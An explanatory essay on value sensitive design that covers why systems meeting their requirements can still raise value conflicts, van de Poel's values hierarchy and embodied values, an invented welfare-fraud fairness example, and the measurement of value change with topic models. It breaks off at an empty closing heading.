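# Why systems that meet their design requirements can still raise new value conflicts in use

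## What does it mean to design a system for values?

Value sensitive design is an approach to technology in which designers build ethically important values, such as privacy, safety or fairness, into a system from the start. Batya Friedman, a researcher at the University of Washington, and her colleagues have developed it since the mid-1990s. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, list browser privacy and implantable medical devices among the applications of the approach. Related approaches include privacy-by-design and value-based engineering. The philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, uses his title as the name for all of these approaches. They rest on the assumption that a technology's social effects depend on its design as well as its use, so designers can make some outcomes more likely than others.

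A team that designs a system for values names the values at stake, turns each into design requirements (specific conditions that an engineer can check), and tests the system against them. Even if the system passes, people may find once it is in use that it affects a value nobody had written down.

### Values, preferences and norms

A value is a standard by which people judge something good or bad. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, the chapter in which Friedman, Kahn and Borning set out the method, first defined a value more loosely, as whatever "a person or group of people consider important in life", with examples ranging from children and friendship to morning tea. The 2017 survey narrowed this definition by adding a focus on ethics and morality.

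Van de Poel finds even the narrower wording risky, because some people think it important to treat others differently because of their race, gender or age, and that does not make discrimination valuable. He defines a value as something people have reason to value, whether or not they do. The test in his lecture slides, also titled *Design for values*, is whether a feature gives people a reason to respond well to the thing that has it, even if other reasons might outweigh that one. A car's safety gives people such a reason, but its being red probably does not, so a buyer who wants a red car has a preference. Preferences also tend to change more easily than values, though values can change too, as *Addressing Value Tensions in the Design of Technologies to Support Older Persons* points out about families and the carers they rely on.

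Norms also differ from values, because they prescribe actions rather than supply a basis for judging. Privacy is a value, for example, and the rule that a doctor must not pass a patient's records to the patient's employer is a norm that serves it. People may follow a norm even if they dislike it. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, takes an example from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. Surveys in Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso show low support for female genital cutting, yet the practice is widespread, because people may comply in the belief that everyone else approves. Van de Poel thinks that, similarly, the values a society expects its members to respect may differ from the ones they hold privately. Psychologists have mostly studied private values, as stable parts of a personality, while many sociologists study shared ones. A designer who tries to discover "people's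 values" could therefore be looking for either kind.

### The three investigations

Value sensitive design combines conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. In conceptual investigations, the design team works out whom a design affects, which values it touches and what those values mean. In empirical investigations, the team studies the people involved through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments. In technical investigations, it examines which values an existing mechanism helps or hinders, or builds a better mechanism. The team goes back and forth among the three, and results from one can overturn conclusions from another.

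An early project on web cookies shows how the method works. Cookies are small files that a website stores on a visitor's computer through the browser. According to Friedman and colleagues, the US Federal Trade Commission found in 2000 that 59% of the websites that collected identifying information neither told users so nor asked for their consent, and 88% of users in a poll that year wanted sites to ask. The researchers began with the conceptual question of what informed consent online would consist of. They drew on the ethics of research with human subjects to develop five criteria. The user must receive accurate information about likely benefits and harms, understand it, act without coercion, be competent to decide, and have a clear opportunity to accept or decline.

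They then evaluated versions of two browsers, Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, from 1995 to 1999 against these criteria. Over that period, cookies became more visible and users gained more ways to refuse them. But in 1999, as in 1995, the browsers accepted every cookie by default without notifying the user. So the group redesigned a third browser, Mozilla, adding a sidebar that showed an entry each time a site set a cookie, red for third-party cookies and green for the rest. Clicking an entry opened a tool for managing that cookie.

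Evaluations during this work exposed a gap in the five criteria for informed consent. People constantly asked for consent may grow numb to the requests, and if the annoyance gets bad enough, they accept or decline without thinking, which defeats the purpose of asking. The researchers added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, so their understanding of informed consent had changed slightly by the end of the project.

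The method rests on the view that a technology's design favours some uses, and its users' goals determine which of those uses occur. Friedman and colleagues reject both the idea that designers simply build values into a device and the idea that society supplies them all afterwards. A screwdriver is good for turning screws, can also serve as a pry bar or a weeding tool, and makes a poor ladle. An online calendar that displays everyone's appointments in detail makes it easy to hold colleagues accountable but hard to keep anything private.

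### Direct and indirect stakeholders

Direct stakeholders use or operate a system, while indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using it. With computerised medical records, the direct stakeholders are doctors, nurses, hospitals and insurers, and the indirect stakeholders are the patients whose medical information is stored. Friedman and colleagues chose this example because designers of such systems had often attended to the direct stakeholders and given too little regard to patients' privacy. When a design cannot fully serve both groups at once, the literature calls the resulting conflict a value tension.

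"Direct stakeholder" and "indirect stakeholder" describe roles, so one person can be both, as when a nurse becomes a patient at her own hospital. The indirect group also has no obvious limit, and for some designs it could probably include everyone. Friedman and colleagues suggest giving priority to people whom the system affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. That is sensible, but a team applying the rule before release has to rely on its own forecast of who those people will be.

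### From animal welfare to square centimetres

"Respect privacy" and "protect animal welfare" are too general for an engineer to build to. Van de Poel's values hierarchy makes such values specific by placing values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. He illustrated it with housing for laying hens in a lecture summarised in the Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018). The value is animal welfare, and the two norms are that a hen should have enough living space and that there should be nests for laying. The norm about space then yields measurable requirements, such as at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area.

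Designers can read the hierarchy in either direction. Reading down, they specify what each level requires of the one below it in this particular setting. Reading up, they ask what each item is for. The 40 centimetres are there for the sake of living space, and the living space is there for the sake of the hen's welfare. Reading up helps when a design already exists and nobody ever stated its values.

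The steps down the hierarchy are not deductions. The figure of 450 square centimetres, about three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, can't be deduced from the idea of welfare. People who know about hens and the egg trade have to supply it, and they might have supplied another. According to EUbusiness' *Welfare of Laying Hens Directive*, the European Union's 1999 directive required at least 550 square centimetres per hen in ordinary cages and 750 in "enriched" ones, and set January 2012 as the latest date for banning ordinary cages. A cage built to the lecture's figure would fail those rules, though the value at the top of the hierarchy is called welfare in both cases.

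To get from a value to a norm, designers also have to choose what the value means. The Delft Design for Values Institute piece treats this step, which van de Poel calls conceptualisation, as important enough to deserve a fourth level in the diagram. Animal welfare, for example, might mean that a hen can satisfy the needs she would have in natural conditions, or it might refer to how she feels, which researchers could try to gauge by measuring stress. These two meanings could lead to different cage designs.

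Van de Poel works the point through for privacy, using the case of a health app:

- If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as it can, store it anonymously where possible and delete it after a time.
- If privacy means control, users must be able to decide who sees which data and to change their minds later, so the app needs an interface for those choices and a database that keeps track of them.
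- If privacy means that information should flow only where the context makes it fitting (to one's doctor, say, and not to one's employer), the designers have to establish the norms for sharing beforehand and build them in.

All of these apps respect "privacy", but they are different apps. In the slides, every finished hierarchy therefore raises the question of whether meeting the requirements counts as respecting the value. Drawing the diagram makes that question easier to ask about a design, but somebody still has to judge the answer.

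Van de Poel's approach also leaves out the decision whether to build a system. An audience member at his lecture asked whether someone who cares about animal welfare should be designing a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question matters morally but said that his approach does not cover it.

### Finding the values

The values at the top of the hierarchy can come from a ready-made list. Friedman and colleagues offered a list of thirteen values that often matter in computer systems, including privacy, trust, accountability, freedom from bias, courtesy and calmness. They meant it as a prompt and said it was incomplete. A list helps a team start quickly and gives the exercise some legitimacy in workplaces where nobody has raised such matters before. But people may treat the listed values as the ones that count and overlook others that are equally important, a danger acknowledged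 in the 2017 survey. For example, Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, judge the thirteen values insufficient for artificial intelligence. They would start instead from a list made for AI, such as that of a European Union expert group, which includes explicability, the demand that people be able to understand what a system does. Scholars also disagree about whether some entries are values at all. *Value-Sensitive Design of Potable Water Reuse* points out that some regard trust as a value, while others see it as something that mediates between values.

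The alternative is to ask stakeholders, which can bring up concerns that no list would contain. Friedman and colleagues warn that asking directly ("What is privacy?") often yields little, because people hold many ideas that they cannot easily reflect on. They advise asking about a concrete situation and then asking why, more than once. They imagine an older person who objects to video monitoring at home. When asked why, she says she does not mind her family knowing that she has visitors, but she does mind their knowing who the visitors are. When asked why again, she says that she might have a new friend, and it is none of their business. The first answer uncovers a disagreement with the family, and the second shows what privacy means to her.

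Interviews also have gaps. Umbrello and van de Poel note that stakeholders may fail to articulate an important value, and that the team may never have identified some of the people it most needed to hear. An older difficulty is that what people value may differ from what they ought to value. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* lists this among the main challenges to value sensitive design, because practitioners let stakeholders' values lead without asking whether they should. Van de Poel proposes examining those values critically, in joint deliberation if possible, while staying open to values that no stakeholder mentioned. He and Umbrello favour using lists and interviews together, which seems right because each can catch some of what the other misses, although neither can cover experiences that nobody has had yet.

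### The charge that values stood still

That last limit is close to the criticism that prompted much of the later research. Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues argue in *Value Change and Technological Design* that existing approaches tend to treat values as static, in that the team establishes the relevant values and their meaning at some point in the design process and then does not revisit them. Their example is sustainability, which was not always a relevant value in the design of energy technologies. Van de Poel (2018) had already complained in *Design for value change* that the literature on value sensitive design paid little attention to how values may change while people adopt and use a system, and he proposed a classification of such changes.

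The method asks designers to specify their intended values at the earliest stage of planning, but Pozzi and Tacq (2024) argue in *From design intentions to critical practice* that many technologies have no clear beginning. Software that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse, for instance, grew out of simpler systems for tracking patients' data, so there was no initial planning stage at which anyone could have chosen its values.

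The criticism is partly unfair to the founders. Friedman and colleagues wrote that unanticipated values and value conflicts often emerge after deployment, and they advised designers to keep the underlying architecture flexible for that reason. ("Emergent values" here means values that come to be at stake for people, although some machine-learning papers, such as *Utility Engineering* (2025), use the phrase for preferences found inside models.) Their example was UrbanSim, a simulation for city planners, which was built in separate modules so that the team could add new measures as new concerns came up. The cookie project also revised its account of informed consent partway through. The criticism is more accurate about where the effort went. The advice about flexibility is one of many practical suggestions, most of which concern work before release. Van de Poel, reviewing three decades of such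 research, finds that researchers still give more attention to eliciting and specifying values than to using, operating and maintaining the technology afterwards. He adds that there are no good methods yet for validating whether a finished design embeds the values its designers intended.

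## How can a system meet its requirements and still raise a value problem?

In its systems engineering handbook, NASA distinguishes verification, which shows that a product meets every "shall" statement in its specification, from validation, which shows that it does what customers and users expect in the environment where they will use it. NASA warns that systems sometimes pass verification and then fail a critical part of validation. The project then faces delay, rework and compromises with the customer, and is sometimes cancelled.

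Validation catches many mistakes, but it tests a system only against the expectations somebody recorded. Under NASA's procedure, engineers compare the product with written measures of effectiveness and a written account of how people will operate it, focusing on the conditions they expect. A system that disturbs people nobody consulted, in a way nobody anticipated, can therefore pass validation too.

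### The argument in outline

Van de Poel's work suggests a general argument that even careful designers cannot rule this out:

1. Design requirements specify the values that designers identified at one time, for one context, with the help of the people they consulted.
2. A system can meet a specification without serving the value behind it.
3. The outcomes of a system depend on its users and on the institutions around it, as well as on its design.
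4. The standards by which people judge those outcomes can change.
5. Therefore, a system can meet all its requirements and still raise a value problem once it is in use.

Designers write requirements for one setting, but van de Poel notes that the choice of what a value means is largely independent of the setting. If the setting changes, a requirement may therefore stop serving its value even though everyone still agrees on what the value means.

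Tightening the numbers in the requirements or adding a missing value to the list often helps, but it can't help with a value that nobody has thought of yet. The team could also write the outcome into the requirements, for instance "no claimant shall lose her home because of this system". Meeting that requirement would guarantee the result, but nobody could check it before release, because the result depends on what officials, landlords and claimants do. Engineers would still have to find checkable conditions to stand in for that goal.

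This conclusion leaves open how often such problems arise. Requirements are still useful, because without them a team would have nothing to test, and a hen in a cage of the required height is presumably better off than one in a lower cage.

### Three different failures

A system that has passed its tests can still go wrong in three ways. First, it can meet a requirement without achieving the value that the requirement stood for. Van de Poel gives the example of the rebound effect. A product designed for sustainability uses less energy, which makes it cheaper to run, so people may use it more and cancel out the saving. Suppose a new heater uses 20% less energy per hour than the old model, but its owners run it for 25% more hours. The heater meets its efficiency requirement, but it uses as much energy in total as the old one did (0.8 × 1.25 = 1).

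A system can also serve its intended value well and harm another value that was not among its requirements. Van der Weij and colleagues point out that biofuels may help replace fossil fuels, but that producing them may compete with growing food, which raises food prices and causes hunger. Designers of wind turbines aimed mainly for sustainability, and later studies found that the noise can disturb people living nearby and affect their health. Measuring the turbines' output more accurately would not have revealed these effects.

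People sometimes catch such a side effect in time. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* recounts van de Poel's lecture example of the Oosterschelde, an estuary in the Dutch province of Zeeland. The original plan was to dam it off completely to protect the land behind it from high water. Fishermen, water sports enthusiasts and environmental organisations objected that the saltwater ecosystem would disappear. Engineers then designed a semi-open barrier that closes only in severe weather, which kept Zeeland safe and the water salty. The objectors could foresee what a dam would do to the estuary before it was finished, whereas people living near the first wind turbines probably had less information about what the effects would be.

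Finally, the standards for judging a system can change while the system and its effects stay the same. According to van der Weij and colleagues, car designers originally focused on protecting drivers and passengers, but the emphasis has gradually shifted towards cyclists and pedestrians. A car that protects its occupants well but injures pedestrians badly might count as safe under the older priorities and unsafe under the newer ones.

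The difference matters because each failure calls for different evidence. Researchers can check whether the efficient heater saves energy by measuring total energy use, which the team already cared about. To find harm to an unlisted value, someone has to look beyond the list or listen to complaints. Measuring the car would not show that people have come to expect more of it, so researchers would have to study people's judgements.

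The same problem can be described in different ways, depending on how broadly the designers understood their values. For example, a wind turbine's noise is a failure to realise sustainability if its designers took sustainability to include the well-being of people living nearby. If they took it to mean only clean electricity, the noise harms a value that was missing from their list.

### Intended, embodied and realised values

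In 2020 van de Poel set out three terms that help locate such gaps. The intended value is the one designers aim for. The embodied value is the one a design serves when used properly, because it was designed to. The realised value is the one that results in practice.

The concept of embodied value exists because neither designers' intentions nor a system's results are a good basis for assessing its design. Designers can aim for safety and still build something dangerous. Results are a better guide, but nobody knows them until the system is in use, and they may have little to do with the design. For example, one fatal crash may not show that a self-driving car is unsafe, because the circumstances may have been exceptional or someone may have misused the car.

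For an artefact to embody a value, two conditions must hold:

- Its designers designed it for that value.
- Using it properly is conducive to that value.

The conditions must also be connected, so that the artefact serves the value because of its design and not by luck. "Proper use" means following the artefact's use plan, which describes how people should use the artefact to achieve certain goals.

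Sea dikes satisfy both conditions for safety. Engineers design them to protect people against flooding, and we can assume they do. A badly designed pacemaker satisfies only the condition about intention. Its designers aimed at human well-being, but the device does not contribute to it and so does not embody it. A bread knife is the reverse case with respect to killing. It is quite suitable for killing, but its designers made it to cut bread, and killing is not part of its use plan. Van de Poel concludes that it does not embody the disvalue of killing.

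A recommender system, which suggests material such as videos or articles, is a harder case. Suppose its designers want only to serve their customers, but it systematically contributes to filter bubbles, in which people mostly see material that fits what they already believe. Nobody designed the system for untruth, so by van de Poel's conditions it does not embody untruth. He concedes that this may seem wrong when the harm is so regular. But if he gave up the condition about intention, he would have to say that the bread knife embodies killing, and that most objects embody the values and disvalues of every use anyone might make of them.

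Van de Poel keeps the condition but argues that when a system regularly produces a harm, its designers and users eventually acquire a duty to redesign it. At first they may be excused because they did not intend the harm. Once it keeps happening, that excuse no longer holds, and they have to intend the opposite value and design for it. He would therefore say that the recommender fails to embody certain positive values, rather than that it embodies negative ones.

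This duty is plausible, but van de Poel does not say how often a harm must recur before the duty begins. Knowledge also seems to matter, since people can hardly redesign a system to avoid a harm they are unaware of. But if the duty depended on knowledge alone, a company could escape it by never checking what its product does, so the duty to redesign probably has to come with a duty to check for harms.

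### Which part to change

When the realised value differs from the intended one, van de Poel describes three feedback loops through which people can respond:

- They can change the use. If the design embodies the intended value, the trouble may lie in how people use it, and the design can stay as it is.
- They can change the design. If the design does not embody the intended value, as with the faulty pacemaker, better use will not be enough.
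- They can revise the intended values. If the outcome is an unforeseen side effect, designers may need to aim at something they had left out. If an AI system unexpectedly turns out to discriminate, for example, they may have to add fair treatment to the values they design for.

Adding a value to the list of intended values has no effect by itself, so revising the list normally also leads to a change in the system's design or use.

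The design that people change need not be that of a device. A sociotechnical system consists of technical devices together with the people who use and run them and the rules those people follow. Van de Poel holds that such a system can embody a value even if some of its components do not, provided that the system serves the value because of the components that somebody designed for it. To build a new value into an existing system, people may therefore need to change only one component. He thinks that rules are often a good candidate, because they govern how people deal with each other and with the equipment. (Systems that learn after release add a complication, since they can lose a value that their designers built in.)

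### An invented example: benefit claims

In *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, Kudina and van de Poel (2024) apply this way of thinking to an algorithm that a government agency uses to find possible welfare fraud. Researchers have proposed several conflicting fairness metrics for such algorithms, so the agency has to know which injustices are likely in its setting before it can choose one. Even a well-chosen metric is not enough to make the system fair, because fairness also depends on whether officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, whether the agency cares more about finding fraud or about avoiding unjust accusations, and whether citizens can object, supply further evidence and appeal to someone independent.

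An invented example shows how large the effect of such arrangements can be. A benefits agency uses a tool to select claims for checks. The tool is fixed, so it does not learn from new cases. The agency's fairness requirement is that the tool must wrongly flag the same percentage of honest claimants in each of two groups. There are 1,000 honest claimants in each group, and the tool wrongly flags 5% of them in both, so it meets the requirement exactly. But each flag delays payment by eight weeks. In group A, 40% of the claimants need the money for rent, and in group B only 2% do. If the tool makes mistakes about these claimants as often as about the others in their group, the result is as follows:

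| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly flagged (5%) | 50 | 50 |
| Share who need the payment for rent | 40% | 2% |
| Households whose homes are endangered | 20 | 1 |

The requirement covers only the error rate, but the number of endangered households is that rate multiplied by the number of honest claimants and by the share who need the payment for rent.

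Practical fairness checks make a similar comparison. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes one for models that flag people for further review. The check calculates false flags as a share of each group and reports a disparity if the gap between the highest and lowest shares exceeds a chosen threshold. Its stated purpose is to show whether the burden of false flags falls equally across groups. For these 2,000 claimants, the gap would be zero. But equal shares mean an equal burden only if a false flag does about the same harm to everyone.

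Some researchers do consider the harm that errors cause. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines tools that universities and schools use to predict which students will succeed. If such a tool wrongly labels a successful student "at risk", the student takes up an advising slot that someone else needed and may suffer stigma. If it wrongly labels a struggling student "successful", an adviser may never hear of that student. How bad each error is depends on how advisers use the tool. In the benefits example, the harm also depends on the household, because the same error and eight-week delay would inconvenience one household but might cause another to lose its home.

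A more accurate tool would endanger fewer households, but it would not remove the inequality. With an error rate of 1% in both groups, the tool would endanger 4 households in group A and an average of 0.2 in group B, which is still twenty to one. The agency could instead aim for one endangered household in each group by cutting group A's error rate to 0.25% and leaving group B's at 5%. But honest claimants in group B would then be twenty times as likely as those in group A to face a delay, and the tool would fail the equal-error requirement. An equal risk of a false flag and an equal risk of losing one's home are both reasonable readings of fairness. As long as the tool makes any errors, the agency cannot achieve both by adjusting the error rates.

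The agency could achieve both by paying claimants while it checks them, so that a false flag would delay nobody's money. It would pay some fraudulent claims for longer and might not recover the money. But changing the payment rule can make an unfair system much fairer, even though the software and its test result, 5% in each group, stay the same.

The officials use the tool as planned and the tool meets its specification, so the agency gains little by retraining the officials or correcting the software. It has to revise its aims, either by adding housing security to its values or by adopting a fuller understanding of fairness, and then redesign the payment rule. This duty falls most naturally on the agency, because the firm that supplied the software may have no say over payments.

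The same problem could develop over time. Suppose that in the tool's first year only 2% of the claimants in each group needed the payment for rent, so the tool endangered one household in each. If rents then rose where group A lives, until 40% of its claimants needed the payment for rent, the number of endangered households in that group would rise from 1 to 20 with no change in the tool, its error rates or anybody's values. The public's standards could also change. If people came to think it wrong to leave any honest claimant without the money for eight weeks, all 100 delays would count as failures, including the 79 that endangered nobody's home.

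### Do designers' intentions matter?

The philosopher of technology Michael Klenk rejects the idea that an artefact's embodied value depends on what its designers intended. He calls accounts like van de Poel's "intentional history" accounts, as Steinert (2024) notes in *Maintenance of Value and the Value of Maintenance*.

Klenk first objects that intentions are hard to discover. Someone who chooses wood for a component may want to save money, buy locally or make the object pleasant to touch, and the wood looks the same in each case. Design documents help where they survive. But a manufacturer may copy a prototype exactly and have quite different aims from its inventor, so two physically identical objects could embody different values.

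He also objects that past intentions cannot change, so on an intentional account an artefact can lose its embodied value by ceasing to work but can't acquire a new one. That seems wrong when people repurpose a technology, as when they listened to religious sermons on portable cassette players.

Klenk instead bases embodied value on affordances, which are the actions an object makes possible for particular people in particular circumstances. A chair affords lifting to a strong adult but may not afford it to a small child. An artefact embodies a value if there is reason to welcome what it enables people to do, and a disvalue if there is reason to oppose it. On this view, an AK-47 is bad because it makes killing easy, whatever its designer intended. The recommender system would presumably also embody a disvalue if it makes it easy for people to stay misinformed.

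Van de Poel replies to the point about change that when users work out a new way of using an object and pass it on to others, they redesign it. He counts this as redesign because it produces a new use plan, even if the object is physically the same. Cassette players could therefore come to embody new values after they left the factory. The reply works, but it stretches the word "design" and doesn't make intentions easier to discover.

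Klenk has to avoid finding too many values in everything. A person can kill someone with a spoon, but Klenk does not want to say that spoons are as bad as rifles. He therefore asks how many people would be able to use an object in a given way, how likely they would be to succeed if they tried, and how normal the circumstances are. He accepts that "normal" has no neutral definition and depends on people's practical interests. So his account relies partly on a judgement about normal use, where van de Poel's relies on the designers' use plan.

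A system can meet its requirements and still raise a value problem whether embodied values depend on designers' intentions or on affordances. If they depend on affordances, a design may embody values and disvalues that its designers never considered, so meeting their own requirements shows even less about the values it embodies. Affordances also depend on users and circumstances, so they can change while the object stays the same. On Klenk's view, designers would assess a design by studying what it makes easy, for whom and under what conditions, rather than by asking whether it fulfils their plan. The two approaches are compatible in practice. Van de Poel mentions both as explanations of how a design can make some values more likely to result from use, and Klenk allows that intentions may also give artefacts value.

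### Are values made in use?

Other critics deny that designers can put values into technology at all. In their view, a line of computer code contains no fairness or bias. They hold that technology and society continually shape each other, a view called co-production, and that people attribute values to a device based on its effects and their relation to it.

For example, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker studied an online advertisement for science and engineering jobs that was deliberately worded to be gender-neutral. A social network still showed it to fewer women than men. Advertisers compete especially hard to reach younger women, so advertising to them costs more, and the network's algorithm optimized for lower costs. People reasonably called the outcome biased, but the bias came from the auction, the other bidders and the algorithm together. These critics argue that talk of "embedding"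 values hides these combined causes and encourages the belief that better code will solve the problem.

Much like the founders of value sensitive design, Van de Poel argues that design leaves the outcome open but still determines which actions are available to users. The advertising case supports this, since a network that reserved some space for job advertisements regardless of price would have produced a different result. In the benefits example, officials could not pay claimants during a check if the payment software could not mark a claim as both under review and payable.

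The criticism also applies more to claims about code alone than to claims about sociotechnical systems, which include people and rules. Kudina and van de Poel accept that values and technologies shape each other. In their view, values guide people through morally problematic situations and also result from people's dealings with technology, which can show that an old value no longer fits or give rise to a new one.

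To say that the benefits system met its requirement but was unfair, people need a standard of fairness to compare it with. They can use the standards they hold at the time, even if values are made wholly in use and none seems settled. A claimant who is about to lose her home can object without a permanent definition of fairness, and she can also appeal to the agency's own stated aims. The co-production view rules out treating the designers' written interpretation of fairness as final, which supports the premise that requirements record the values that particular people found at a particular time.

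Technology can also keep values stable. Steinert argues that philosophers have focused on design and on how technology disrupts values, and have neglected maintenance. Roads, fuel stations and combustion engines have helped to stabilise values such as individual independence and the car as a status symbol. In Germany, drivers and the car industry still strongly resist attempts to introduce a nationwide motorway speed limit. Maintenance can change a system's values, because the people who repair and upgrade it may build in values that its designers never intended. But often it keeps the existing arrangement going. In the benefits agency, an eight-week delay could last for years without anyone deciding that it should, because the staff keep the payment system running as they found it.

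## What kinds of value change occur, and how have they been measured?

A technology may stay in use for decades while the values people judge it by change. Van de Poel's 2018 classification covers five kinds of value change. A new value can arise, or an existing value can become relevant to a technology for the first time. A value that is already relevant can change in priority, in meaning, or in specification (how designers translate it into requirements).

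### Five kinds of change

New values are rare. De Wildt, van de Poel and Chappin observe in *Tracing Long-term Value Change in (Energy) Technologies* (2021) that many of today's values, such as beauty, truth and safety, have a long history. Their example of a new value is sustainability. Some of the concerns behind it go back to antiquity, but the notion is recent and seems to have arisen from the need to balance economic development against environmental limits. Not everyone would accept this example, since the psychologist Shalom Schwartz holds that all people share the same ten basic values. Van de Poel points out that on this theory only the relative importance of those values can change.

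More often, an old value becomes relevant to a technology that people had not previously judged by it. Health, for example, became a consideration in wind turbine design only after studies of turbine noise. The designers of the first steamboats knew little about the dangers of boilers, and safety became a main concern after several had exploded. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* (2023) adds the case of ride-sharing apps, whose use unexpectedly contributed to violence against women, including rape and murder. The remedies included better driver screening, an emergency button and a way to share ride details with trusted contacts.

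Researchers do not always distinguish between a new value emerging and an existing value becoming relevant to a technology. Van der Weij and colleagues write that truth and harm prevention "emerged as new values" on social media once fake news and polarisation had spread. People valued truth long before social media, so only its relevance to running a social network can be new. The distinction matters to designers because they could have found health or truth on a list of values, but not a value that did not yet exist.

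The shift in car safety from occupants towards cyclists and pedestrians illustrates a change in priority, though van der Weij and colleagues concede that it can also count as a change in specification. The ranking of values has changed if occupant safety and pedestrian safety are separate values, but if safety is a single value, designers have extended its requirements to people outside the car.

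A value's meaning can change while its name stays the same. People once understood privacy more often in terms of space, such as having a room of one's own, and now commonly understand it in terms of data. The older meaning still matters. In small-scale trials of Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a built-in camera, people felt that the device invaded their privacy even when it was not collecting any information, so even perfect data protection would not have made them comfortable.

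Finally, designers can keep a value and its meaning but change the requirements they derive from it, as the European rules on hen cages did for animal welfare. De Wildt and colleagues describe how this happened with refrigerators. To make refrigerators safe, engineers used to require a nonflammable coolant, so they chose chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). After scientists discovered the hole in the ozone layer and governments banned CFCs, engineers reconsidered flammable coolants and changed the safety requirement to a low risk of explosion. This was easier to achieve because refrigerators now need far less coolant than in the 1930s.

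### How a change in values can cause a conflict

Value change happens over time, whereas a value conflict can exist at a single moment, when no available design fully serves two values at once. An invented example separates the two. Suppose a carmaker scores two designs out of ten for how well they protect people:

| | Occupants | Pedestrians | Score if occupants count for 80% | Score if both count equally |
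|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 9 | 4 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Design B | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The conflict exists from the start because neither design is best for everyone. When priorities change, the conflict remains, but B replaces A as the better compromise. Cars already built to design A stay on the road, and people now judge them by a standard their designers did not use.

A newly relevant value can create a conflict where designers had seen none. Planners who judge a wind farm only by its clean electricity have no reason to keep turbines away from houses. Once they also consider the neighbours' health, they may have to choose between a site that produces more electricity and one that disturbs less sleep. Such a conflict can lead to another value change. In the refrigerator case, concern for the ozone layer ruled out the coolant that engineers had chosen for safety, and they resolved the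 conflict partly by changing what they required of a safe refrigerator.

Such mismatches are especially hard to correct in energy systems, according to de Wildt and colleagues, because power stations and networks operate for decades and are expensive to adapt.

### Tracing values in texts

Counting how often a word such as "privacy" appears in old and new documents is an imperfect way to measure value change, because authors often discuss a value without naming it. An article about encryption, for example, may concern privacy without containing the word. Keywords can also have other meanings, as when "private" refers only to ownership. Adding keywords finds more relevant articles but also more irrelevant ones.

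De Wildt and colleagues instead use probabilistic topic models, computer programs that find groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. Each topic is a probability distribution over a vocabulary, so a topic for wind energy would give high probabilities to "wind", "turbine" and "farm". To make a topic represent a value, they supply "anchor words" that steer the program towards it. They then calculate the percentage of each year's articles that address the topic. Using their privacy topic, they found an article that describes a way of combining readings from household electricity meters. Its title, keywords and abstract never mention privacy, but combining readings is a recognised way to protect it.

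Choosing the anchor words takes some trial and error. In a collection of 21,731 scientific articles on nuclear energy, using "sustainability" alone produced a topic that also contained unrelated words such as "proliferation". Adding "renewable energy" improved the topic but narrowed it to green electricity, and the topic missed 293 articles that contained words such as "sustainable". The researchers settled on five near-synonyms, including "renewable" and "durable".

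They then tested one hypothesis for each kind of change, using scientific articles, mostly about energy:

| Kind of change | What the researchers expected | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| New value | Sustainability emerged in energy policy in the 1980s | It appeared in the 1970s and eventually featured in over 40% of articles |
| New relevance | Efficiency and cost come first, and moral and social values follow | This was largely true, and justice appeared only in the 2010s |
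| Priority | A change in priorities affects how fast a technology spreads | Safety became more prominent than economic viability in articles on nuclear energy after the late 1980s, and installations of new reactors fell from the 1990s |
| Meaning | Privacy increasingly concerns information | Private communication received more attention, but all eight meanings tested coexisted |
| Specification | Designers specify nuclear safety differently over time | Passive safety gained ground from the late 1980s without replacing other approaches |

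The sustainability result shows the method's main advantage. Authors did not use the word until the late 1980s, so a keyword search would have dated the value about a decade later than the method did. De Wildt and colleagues suggest that people first expressed the idea in words such as "renewable". That is plausible, but an author who recommended renewable energy in the 1970s may have been worried about oil supplies rather than the environment, and someone would have to read the articles to find out.

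Justice became a topic for most of the energy technologies at about the same time, although they were at different stages of development. They are unlikely to have all begun causing injustice in the same decade, so the researchers suspect a broader change in society.

The results on nuclear energy are harder to interpret. Articles may mention safety more often because engineers value it more, or because they have found more ways to improve it. The figures also cannot show that concern for safety stopped the building of reactors. Other research suggests that reactor orders in the United States had stopped before safety became the main worry. Counting mentions also does not distinguish approval from criticism. Several articles mention active safety systems, which need an operator or an electrical signal to shut a reactor down, only when arguing for passive ones, which rely on natural forces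 such as gravity.

Vocabulary can also change without any change in values. Suppose that 30 of every 100 articles on electricity meters deal with privacy in both 2000 and 2020, but only 10 use the word "privacy" in 2000 and 25 do in 2020. A keyword search would show a rise from 10% to 25%, although the concern had not grown. A topic model should do better, but researchers choose its anchor words and may know current vocabulary best. If the model recognised 15 of the older articles and 27 of the newer ones, it would still show a false rise from 15% to 27%. A measure can also miss a real change. The share could stay at 30% while articles shifted from privacy in people's homes to the privacy of their data. Researchers can detect that shift only if they build a separate topic for each meaning, as de Wildt and colleagues did.

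The group has turned the method into a tool called ValueMonitor, which de Wildt and van de Poel (2023) offer in *ValueMonitor software* to anyone who wants to analyse how moral values have changed. De Wildt told Lafuente Alcazar and Dokkum (2023), in *How to better understand value change?*, that the pilot version used only Dutch news articles from a fairly short period. He had also noticed that scientific papers discuss privacy more positively than the news does, so policymakers could form different impressions of a value depending on which texts the tool searched.

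More recently, researchers have tried to capture more than how often a value comes up. A collection described in 2026 contains 2,648 news articles and political manifestos in nine languages. Trained annotators marked the values expressed in each text and whether the text presents each value as attained or constrained. Developers can use the collection to check whether a program recognises values as a careful reader would, though it does not measure change by itself.

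### Values during the pandemic

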